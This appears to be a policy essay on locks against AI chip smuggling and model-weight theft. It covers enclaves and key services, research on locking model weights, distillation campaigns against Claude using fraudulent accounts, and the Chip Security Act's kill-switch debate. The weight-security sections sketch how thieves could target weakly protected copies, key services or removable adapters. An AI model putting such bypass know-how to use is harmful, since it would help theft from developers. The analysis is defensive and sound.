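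Nobody seems to have measured how much a locked chip would sell for. The closest evidence comes from independent repair shops that Gamers Nexus visited in China, which take valuable components from the dead circuit boards of banned graphics cards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. These shops are not necessarily involved in smuggling, but their work shows that a broken card can still be worth a fair amount. Part of that value is in the processor, which often survives when the board fails. A lock inside the processor would eliminate that part of the value, but the memory and other components could still be sold.

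The repair shops also make buyers less dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia still has some influence, since Patel and colleagues report that it works directly with Chinese AI companies to make their models run well on its chips. Losing that help would slow the companies down, but the chips would keep working. Nvidia's service visits have not prevented smuggling. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips as smuggled.

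News that a lock works could spread quickly in this market. A dealer with a testing rig would find out within minutes that a chip's licence had expired, and would refuse to pay full price.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies already rent chips abroad on a large scale, which is a form of displacement. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A lock designed to stop diversion would not affect a rented chip, because the chip stays with its registered owner in the country where it is supposed to be.

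The United States began to restrict these rentals on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs an export licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a lot of computing power to certain companies. (This licence is unrelated to the expiring licences that would be loaded onto a chip.) The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media.

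The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one data centre or a linked group of them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 16,000 units. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s. A Chinese company might stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres. That would be good enough for many uses but would make training a large model much slower.

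The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips whoever their customers are, because the American government considers diversion especially likely there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

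Patel and colleagues had argued against restricting rentals. They said that American companies earn money from rentals, and that the government can see what Chinese developers are doing and could cut off their access "almost instantly". That is more control than any published chip lock would provide, and it needs no new hardware, because the data centre's owner can close the customer's account. But a Chinese developer can do a great deal of work before anyone cuts it off. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said such remote use "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

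The rule could increase smuggling, because Chinese companies that lose access to legally rented chips may be willing to pay more for smuggled ones. Nanos and colleagues report that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, which would put more unlocked second-hand chips on the market in countries that smugglers already use. But Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, so smugglers may find fewer new servers to buy. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

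The rule does not cover some rentals. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A lock that checked a chip's location would not prevent this either, because the chips would be in the United States.

### Smuggling that nobody detects

Epoch AI thinks most smuggling probably goes undetected, so the known cases may be unusual. Many came to light because a little-known company ordered far more chips than it could plausibly use. A smuggler who orders a believable number of servers for a real data centre, then sends a few of them to China, might never be detected. A key holder would also have little reason to refuse that customer's licences, so locks may work worst against the smugglers that investigators know least about.

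Undetected smuggling would also make it hard to tell whether a lock had worked. Suppose smugglers move 400,000 chips a year and investigators detect a quarter, or 100,000. A lock that also reports each chip's location might halve smuggling to 200,000 chips but double the share detected to half. Investigators would still detect 100,000 chips, so the lock would seem to have had no effect. The price gap in China between chips with a lock and similar chips without one might be a better measure.

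## What a lock can do to a stolen copy of model weights

Someone who steals a file of model weights can keep copying it, which a smuggler can't do with a server. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the developer of the Claude models. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills a terabyte, and a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 13 minutes, so a developer who noticed an hour later would be too late to stop it.

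An on-command lock can't disable a stolen copy of readable weights, so any lock on the weights has to be in place before the theft. The thief still needs AI chips to run the model, and an expiring licence on those chips might hinder that. Otherwise the developer can only try to find every copy and have it deleted. Meta made people accept its terms before they could download its LLaMA models, and one leaked anyway, as Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues mention in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024). Anyone who obtained the leaked copy could pass it on without having agreed to the terms.

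### Keeping weights encrypted until the model runs

A developer can encrypt the weights file, making it unreadable without the key, and release the key only to hardware that has proved, through attestation, that it is genuine and running approved software. This is a default lock. It leaves a thief with less than a phone or server lock does, because an encrypted file has no screen or memory modules to sell, so *s* is zero in the formula for the thief's expected gain.

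The model runs inside an "enclave", a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* and the guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe much the same sequence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a separate key-management service. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The company that runs the servers starts an enclave containing an approved program, and copies the encrypted file into it.
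3. The hardware measures the program and signs an attestation report. The report includes a temporary public key that the enclave has just generated.
4. The key service checks the signature and the measurements. If they are right, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can read the reply.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, loads the model and starts answering users.

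The last step is unavoidable with current technology. A model works by multiplying its weights with the user's input, so the hardware needs the unencrypted numbers. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for AI models. The weights are therefore readable while the model runs, though only in the protected memory of the main processor and the AI chip. That memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a server that thieves unplugged and took away would contain only the encrypted file.

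The AI chip needs its own protection because it is separate from the main processor. The H100 has this protection built in and can receive encrypted data. Engineers can also attach a chip without such features to an enclave on the main processor, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement "is not airtight".

Running a model in an enclave seems to slow it only slightly. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford University's Hazy Research group, reports that an enclave added less than 1% to the delay for Qwen-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, on long inputs. The group calls its system an academic demonstration. The largest models run on many connected chips, and protecting the connections could add more delay.

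Developers also have good reason to pay for this lock, since they own the weights and would suffer from their theft. Privacy is a second reason, because an enclave can hide users' questions from the company running the servers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services with this protection by mid-2027. It also points out that stealing the weights would then require breaking the same protections that keep users' questions private.

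### Readable copies outside the enclave

The enclave protects weights while a model answers users. Developers usually train the model elsewhere, and they may keep backups or give researchers a copy to study. A thief needs only one readable copy and can look for the least protected one.

Suppose a thief would fail 70% of the time at the servers that answer users, and 90% of the time at each of three other places where readable copies exist. If the attempts are independent, a thief who tries all four fails at every one 51% of the time (0.7 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>). If enclaves raise the failure rate at the servers to 99%, the thief still gets a copy 28% of the time, so the developer would also have to protect or delete the other copies.

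Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to do that. A developer can guard the training computers closely, then encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the readable originals. Or it can train the model inside an enclave, so that a readable copy never exists outside one. The second option would prevent even the developer's own staff from reading the weights, which could make ordinary research on the model harder.

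Attackers could also target the key service. It is most convenient to have the cloud company that stores the weights run it, but someone who took over the developer's administrator account there could authorise themselves to decrypt the weights. A developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machines, though building it securely is difficult. It can also keep the service inside the enclave. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the service only when a model needs to start.

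The key service gives the developer a limited on-command lock. Enclaves let a customer run a model in its own data centre without ever having readable weights. If the customer moved the servers to a forbidden country, the developer could refuse to release the key the next time the model started. A model already running would keep running until it was restarted. A fault in the key service could also leave honest customers unable to restart their models.

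### Locks inside the model

Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves depend on a key or a particular kind of chip. Such a lock might be useful for a model on a phone or in a car, where the developer doesn't control the hardware. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) calls this active locking, as opposed to passive verification, which can help owners prove that a copy is theirs but doesn't stop anyone from using it.

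Clifford and colleagues tested "soft" locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. One of them relies on pruning, a common way of speeding up a model by removing some of its weights. Some chips have circuits for running pruned models and others don't. The researchers retrained each model to work at one level of pruning, *p*<sub>1</sub>, and fail at another, *p*<sub>2</sub>, by minimising

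*loss* = *E*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) + λ(ε − *E*(*p*<sub>2</sub>))<sup>2</sup>.

*E* measures how wrong the model's answers are. The first term rewards good answers at the authorised level. The second pushes the error at the other level towards a high target, ε, which the researchers set to 5, and λ sets the weight of this second term. In a task with ten possible answers, giving each one an equal chance produces an error of about 2.3, so a target of 5 pushes the model towards confident mistakes.

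The table shows the results when the lock targeted models with a quarter of their weights removed.

| Model and task | Accuracy when authorised | Accuracy when unauthorised | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, judging whether a review is positive | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18, sorting pictures into 10 classes | 93% | 10% | 10% |
| ResNet50, sorting pictures into 100 classes | 78% | 1% | 1% |

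The authorised versions were about as accurate as the original models. But a thief can avoid the loss of accuracy on the wrong chip by making it imitate the right one in software. In a test with OPT, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, this cut the speed roughly in half, from 4,692 word fragments a second to 2,468. The slowdown would hurt someone trying to sell access to the model at a competitive price, but a government that wanted the model for its own use could buy twice as many chips.

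The researchers also attacked their own locks. Retraining restored most of the models' accuracy in some cases but not others, and a much less demanding method also worked on some of them. A related lock, which depends on how a chip stores numbers, failed when the authorised user's chip and the thief's used formats that were too similar. On ResNet18, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the authorised user and only six points more for the thief.

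"Hard" locks use a measurable quirk of the chip as an encryption key, so the weights are useless without that key. All three ways of scrambling the weights reduced ResNet18's accuracy to chance when the key was wrong. But keys of this kind can be weak. One such key, the time a chip takes to do a standard calculation, has at most about a million possible values (2<sup>20</sup>), and some different models of Nvidia chip gave the same value. A lock tied only to the type of chip would do little to stop someone with smuggled chips of the right type.

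A third kind of key comes from random differences in a chip's memory and can identify a single chip. Clifford and colleagues consider it infeasible to work out this key without the chip. But ResNet18 has little more than ten million weights, and a model with a trillion has about 100,000 times as many. A developer that runs a large model on thousands of chips would also have to lock the model again whenever it replaced a chip. Clifford and colleagues also state that none of their locks provides security by itself against a knowledgeable attacker with enough access. A large developer would probably get more protection from ordinary encryption and an enclave.

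Some earlier locks needed a new round of training for every new key, but *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes a later lock that stays in place while the owner updates the model. Owners with the key could retrain their models as well as if there were no lock, while accuracy without the key fell almost to the level of random guessing. The paper leaves large language models for future work.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) applies a lock to language models. The lock scrambles the model's internal values with secret transformations similar to rotations. These lose no information, so the right key can undo them exactly. Users without the key get a dummy response.

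*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses a similar idea to keep private data from leaking. A key at the start of a prompt activates an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, that can reveal the data. The model used this adapter for all 253 test prompts with the correct key, and a protective adapter for all 253 with a wrong key and all 252 with no key. These are good results, but a true failure rate of about 1.2% could still produce no failures in 253 attempts, and an attacker might try thousands of times.

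The tests also cover only people who can do no more than type prompts, whereas someone with a stolen copy can alter the model, including the part that checks for the key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* raises another problem with adapters. They only add to a model, so a thief can leave them out and still have a usable one. That may be acceptable if the goal is to protect private data in the adapter, but not if it is to protect the model itself.

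### Copying the answers

Distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. Developers often distill their own models to produce cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, but anyone who can open an account can attempt it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes further campaigns to seven companies and gives counts for five of them.

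| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ too much to show a trend. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the issue and has asked the American government for help. But three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also describe distillation on this scale. In a joint advisory of September 2026, they name six Chinese companies and conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knows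 about it.

This doesn't prove that locks on weights have displaced thieves into distillation. The agencies date the campaigns to late 2024 at the latest, and the companies may never have considered stealing weights. But distillation affects how well a lock has to work, because a would-be thief will compare the two. A rival will prefer theft only if

(1 − *d*)*V* − *C* > *D*,

where *D* is the net gain from distillation and *d* is now the chance that the thief fails to get a readable copy. Suppose that the weights are worth $1 billion to a rival, that stealing them would cost $50 million, and that distillation would bring a net gain of $380 million. A lock that held more than 57% of the time would make distillation the better choice. If distillation were impossible, the lock would have to hold more than 95% of the time to make theft unprofitable.

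A lock on weights is therefore more likely to deter a company that can distil the model instead, though the developer still loses some of its advantage. So measures against distillation could also make stealing weights more attractive. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. The weights of these models would be the hardest to replace by other means, so they most need a good lock.

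The distillation campaigns offer some evidence of displacement, since blocking one route mostly sent the companies to another. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards interfered. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. When Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, the company quickly moved its requests to another group. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

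The three agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the distillers gain less. The idea is the same as a tag that stains stolen clothes, and it carries a similar risk of false activation. An honest business that sends millions of requests may look like a distiller, and its owners might not realise they were getting worse answers.

Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls did not cover large-scale distillation in June 2026. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can stop it. His doubt seems plausible for models anyone can use, since a developer can't sell answers without letting customers see them.

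### Which thieves would give up

Criminals who want to sell access to a stolen model may need little deterrence. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a government such as Russia's couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the scale. The exception would be an excellent unreleased model, which customers could not get elsewhere. Encryption should deter most of these resellers, because a buyer would want to see the model working before paying for it.

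Extortion is more promising for a thief without many chips. In May 2026 hackers stole source code from the French developer Mistral and threatened to leak it, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral said its core systems and user data were unaffected. A thief could make the same threat with stolen weights, but the threat would be weak if the weights were encrypted. Source code is harder to lock away because engineers have to read and change it all the time, so extortionists who can't get readable weights may well steal code instead.

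Encryption alone is less effective against insiders, because some have lawful access to the readable weights or the key. If only an enclave can decrypt the weights, far fewer employees can copy them in readable form. The key service can also log every use of the key, which would make an insider more likely to be caught. That risk may deter an employee with a career to lose more than it would deter a foreign hacker.

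But an insider may want something other than weights. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer is charged with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights. Meeting discussions about how to train a model could still be valuable to a rival, and a lock on the weights would not protect them.

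Governments are the least likely to give up, because they can use a stolen model in secret, without having to sell it or match anyone's prices. In 2024, RAND defined five levels of security for protecting weights from attackers of different abilities. The top two are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, and are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading hacking groups to the most capable countries. For these levels, RAND strongly recommends enclaves, when available, with protection against physical attack and a key that never leaves the enclave.

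An attacker also needs to succeed only once. Petrie's chip locks are meant to make smugglers pay again for every chip they unlock, but a government that extracts one readable copy of the weights can run it on all its chips without paying to break the lock again. If a government valued a model at $5 billion and thought the lock would hold 90% of the time, an attempt would be worth up to $500 million to it. At 99%, that falls to $50 million, which some governments could still afford. They could also try again with the next model.

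Even so, a lock that only delays a government may be worth having. Weights lose much of their value as better models appear, so an attacker who needs two years to get a readable copy could end up with a model no better than those available for free. The exception is a model that stays dangerous, for example because it can help someone make a weapon. A government could store the encrypted file and wait for a chance to get the key, so the developer would have to protect the key long after retiring the model.

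## Who should hold the keys

Phone locks deter thieves because the victim holds the key. A company that diverts AI chips would itself hold the key, so a lock against diversion needs a different key holder. Most of the dispute over chip locks is about who that should be.

### The owner

Letting owners hold the keys to their own chips carries the least risk of abuse, because an owner who locks a chip by mistake bears the loss and can correct the mistake. It also requires no law, since owners who fear theft already have a reason to protect their chips. Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres for security, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

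A key held by the owner could deter truck thieves and burglars, but it might also help smugglers. A smuggler moving servers through several countries could use it to protect them from hijackers and to keep them locked until the buyer paid. California's phone law let owners turn the lock off. That option does little harm when owners want protection, but someone diverting chips would turn the lock off.

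### The manufacturer

A chip maker already knows the serial number of every chip it has sold and writes the software that runs on them, so it could easily disable chips that a customer reported stolen. How well the lock worked against diversion would depend on how thoroughly the maker investigated its own customers. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American campaign group, quotes his remark in defence of chip tracking. Huang told senators he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Both statements could be true if Nvidia trusted its customers without investigating them closely.

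A manufacturer with the key could also raise the price of renewals or cut off a customer in a commercial dispute, and its home government could order it to disable chips abroad. Hardly anyone seems to want manufacturers to have this power, and Nvidia doesn't want it either.

In an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber (identified as the writer in CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*), Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia says good security uses several layers of protection so that no single flaw can shut down a whole system, and a kill switch would create such a flaw. Governments and companies hurried to remove the Spectre and Meltdown weaknesses after researchers found them in ordinary processors, and Nvidia thinks it would be perverse to add a new weakness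 on purpose. It also expects that doing so would destroy trust in American technology.

In its post, Nvidia rejects the comparison with optional phone features, partly because a kill switch built into the hardware would be permanent. The company likens such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

But a lock would work against diversion because users couldn't control it, which is what Nvidia objects to. The post also attacks "secret" backdoors, but the expiring licences that Petrie and others propose would be public, so every buyer would know about them. It lists CT scanners, self-driving cars and casino machines among the things that depend on Nvidia's processors, but the bill now before Congress covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

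The argument about a single point of failure is much stronger. The attack on Stryker showed how much damage an intruder can do with a company's own tool for wiping devices, and a key to every Nvidia chip would be worth far more to an attacker.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, a device introduced by the National Security Agency in 1993 that encrypted phone calls but let the American government decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group that opposes chip tracking, wrongly describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The equivalent flaw in a chip lock would let a smuggler keep a chip running after its licence had lapsed, not let a hacker turn off a hospital's computers.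 The Clipper Chip is therefore better evidence that such schemes can fail to work than that they endanger lawful users.

### The exporting government

Of the possible key holders, the American government has the best reason to use a lock against smugglers, because it wants to stop diversion and doesn't lose a sale when it refuses a licence. However, it could act only on cases it knew about.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, proposed something close to this in May 2025. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He told Reuters that he would introduce a bill requiring American regulators to make rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. The second rule would make chips locked by default, and the government would hold the key. Foster conceded that the lock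 would be harder to build than tracking, but thought it was time to discuss it with manufacturers.

A government may refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to smuggling, such as a trade dispute or a war. That could disable every chip in a country at once, even though the customers had done nothing wrong. American policy on what China may buy has changed repeatedly. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules for China, was first legal to sell there, then restricted, then approved again in the summer of 2025. With a lock, a government that changed its mind could disable chips it had already let people buy.

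China raised this concern that same summer. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began investigating whether the H20 contained features that could track the chip or shut it down, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. The regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about the alleged backdoor, CPO Magazine reports. Nvidia published its post a few days later and denied that any such feature existed.

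The Chinese government also objects to tracking without a lock. In July 2026 an embassy spokesperson said that the chip bills in Congress would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's concern about the H20 is more than a pretext, although China gains from smuggling and would be expected to oppose anything that makes it harder. Those chips were legal, and few governments would want a rival to be able to turn off their data centres. American officials have raised similar worries about Chinese telecoms equipment.

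### The Chip Security Act, which leaves out the lock

If nobody holds a key that can disable chips remotely, the government has to rely on finding diverted chips and punishing whoever diverted them. The Chip Security Act takes this approach. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and eight members of the House, including Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga, introduced it there on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill required only the tracking half of Foster's plan and left disabling chips as a subject for the government to study.

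The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

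By then the bill had become much milder. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), already allowed inspections and companies' written assurances instead of electronic checks. In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. The table compares the original bills with Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

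| | Bills of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year |
| What counts as a check | Location verification | Inspections, written assurances from reliable companies, timing signals or other methods |
| Study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | Required | Not mentioned |
| If a study finds a useful new mechanism | The Commerce Department must draw up requirements | The Commerce Department may require it |

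The amendment applies only to chips outside the United States. It would let the Commerce Department keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The department could also require companies to report chips that fail a check, after giving them a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. A failed check would not disable a chip, so there could be no false activations, though an honest company might still face an investigation.

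The deterrent would be the risk of getting caught. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the export-control agency "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they go abroad. Location checks would at least show which chips are probably where they should be and which are worth investigating. The American government could then prosecute people within its reach and stop further sales, but the chips already in China would keep running.

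Some critics think even the checks are too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but prosecutors in the Supermicro case say auditors were shown replica servers, which supports the point.

The industry objects that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Both remarks appear in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. However, its new Fleet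 Intelligence requirement involves location checks for government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), so the company presumably thinks such checks are feasible.

The Act now looks likely to become law. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add the Act and two other chip bills to the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's amendment.

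### Two readings of the kill-switch clause

The amendment states that nothing in the measure "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means preventing a chip from working outside a permitted area.

Supporters and opponents of the bill disagree about whether it would require kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that it "explicitly forbids" them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned in 2025 that it would, in effect, require manufacturers to install one.

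Both readings go too far. The clause means that Congress isn't ordering the Commerce Department to require kill switches, but it doesn't forbid the department to require them. The critics treated a study as if it were a requirement, although their fear was more reasonable when they wrote. The House bill of May 2025, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published, directed the department to examine ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, and then to "develop requirements" for any mechanism it found suitable.

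By the end of August 2025, the drafters had shortened the list of things to study (House Rules Committee, 2025). But the list still ends with any other method the secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". An expiring licence would fit that description. A future secretary who wanted locks could argue that the law allows them, and chip makers would reply that the kill-switch clause shows Congress never intended to allow them. Congress could settle the matter by writing that the secretary "may not require" a kill switch.

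CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* interprets an earlier draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip "without due process". That would be a sensible compromise, since it would allow a lock that could be used only through a fair procedure, but the June 2026 amendment contains no due process condition.

Even if the critics are right about where the law could lead, a required lock is years away. If the amendment became law at the end of 2026, the first study would be due by the end of 2028, and the department would then have up to two years to impose whatever the study recommended. The study might be worth having anyway, because the department would have to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism on a large scale and how much each would help to deter diversion, and nobody has good figures for either.

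### Whether lawful buyers would go elsewhere

A common argument against both tracking and locks is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. Transformer describes the fear of an "international exodus" from American technology, which would defeat the US government's aim of having the world's AI run on it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects some countries to turn to Chinese suppliers.

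How much a lock would put buyers off depends on how likely they think a shut-off is. In an invented example, a company pays $34,000 for a chip that loses its value evenly over five years. The company sees a 2% chance each year that a foreign government will disable the chip for good. On average, the chip has 90% of its value left during the first year, 70% during the second, and so on down to 10%, so the expected loss is about

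0.02 × (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.05,

or 5% of the price. A rival chip without a lock would win this customer only if it was nearly as good value already. If the company thought the yearly risk was 20%, the expected loss would be about 40%, after allowing for the chance that the chip had already been disabled. Many customers would then look elsewhere.

An average also understates the problem for a government, because a foreign power would be most likely to disable the chips during a conflict, when losing them would do the most harm. An army might therefore refuse a locked chip that a film studio would buy.

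The evidence from other products is thin. Only one commercial phone ever included the Clipper Chip, which suggests that buyers avoid a government-held key when they can easily do without it. But TSMC relies on ASML's chip-making machines even though they can reportedly be shut off remotely. ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced ones, and TSMC would presumably want them disabled in an invasion.

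Nvidia's sales in China have fallen, but the fall can't show how many customers left because they feared a kill switch, since the American government restricted what Nvidia could sell there during the same period. Reuters puts the sales at $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, an average of $4.25 billion a quarter. In the latest quarter that Faisal reports, they were $2.4 billion, more than 40% below that average.

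Supporters of tracking argue that it would increase lawful sales. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a government that can't tell where chips go has to either tolerate smuggling or block sales to whole regions, but one that could check could approve more customers. Huizenga's amendment follows this logic and calls for the Commerce Department to suggest looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A data centre in Malaysia, where most buyers now need an export licence, might prefer a tracked chip to no chip. It might even accept a chip with a kill switch, though the Action Fund opposes those. A buyer in a country that can already import chips freely would gain much less.

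The amendment would also let the department waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and the department met certain other conditions. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

### Keys that several parties share

A foreign buyer might worry less if no single government could disable its chips. The key for disabling them could be split among several parties, using a simple method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. A straight line starts at a height of 7 and rises by 4 with each step to the right, so its height is 11, 15 and 19 after one, two and three steps. Three parties get one of these numbers each. Any two of them can work out the slope of the line and follow it back to 7. With 11 and 19, the slope is (19 − 11) / 2 = 4, and 11 − 4 = 7. One party alone can't do this,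 because it doesn't know the slope. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. Newer methods let the parties sign a message without putting the whole key together.

A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless the licence is renewed. The American government, the buyer's government and an independent body might share the power to renew it, and they would have to decide how many of them must agree. If all three had to agree, any one of them could shut down the chip by refusing. If one party's approval were enough, no government could cut off a customer alone, but a smuggler would have to fool or bribe only one party.

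The table shows this trade-off. It assumes that each party wrongly refuses 5% of honest customers and wrongly approves 5% of smugglers, and that the parties make their mistakes independently.

| Who must agree to renew | Honest customers refused | Smugglers approved |
|---|---|---|
| A single key holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 14% | 0.01% |

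Requiring two of the three key holders to agree would cut both kinds of error to about a seventh of a single key holder's rate if their errors were independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because they would often make the same mistakes. A smuggler with convincing papers might fool all of them, and two allied governments might refuse a customer together.

The parties holding the keys also need different interests. The Clipper Chip's designers split each key between two agencies so that neither could listen to calls alone. But both agencies belonged to the American government, so the split did little to reassure people who distrusted that government.

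Shared control fits best with proposals for international agreements on AI, such as those in which an outside verifier approves computing jobs. It would be harder to get accepted for export controls, because the American government would have to let others overrule it about chips it had approved for export, and it has shown no sign of wanting to.

### Slower shut-offs, warnings, appeals and records

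Other safeguards would work with any key holder. The simplest is to let licences run out gradually instead of giving anyone an "off" command. This protects against sudden mass shut-offs by a hacker or an angry government. If a data centre has 10,000 chips on 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and renewals stop, it loses about 333 chips a day. Its owner has time to protest, find the fault or move important work elsewhere. If all the licences expire on the same day, the owner may have no time, so the dates need to be spread out. The drawback is that stolen chips also keep working until their licences expire.

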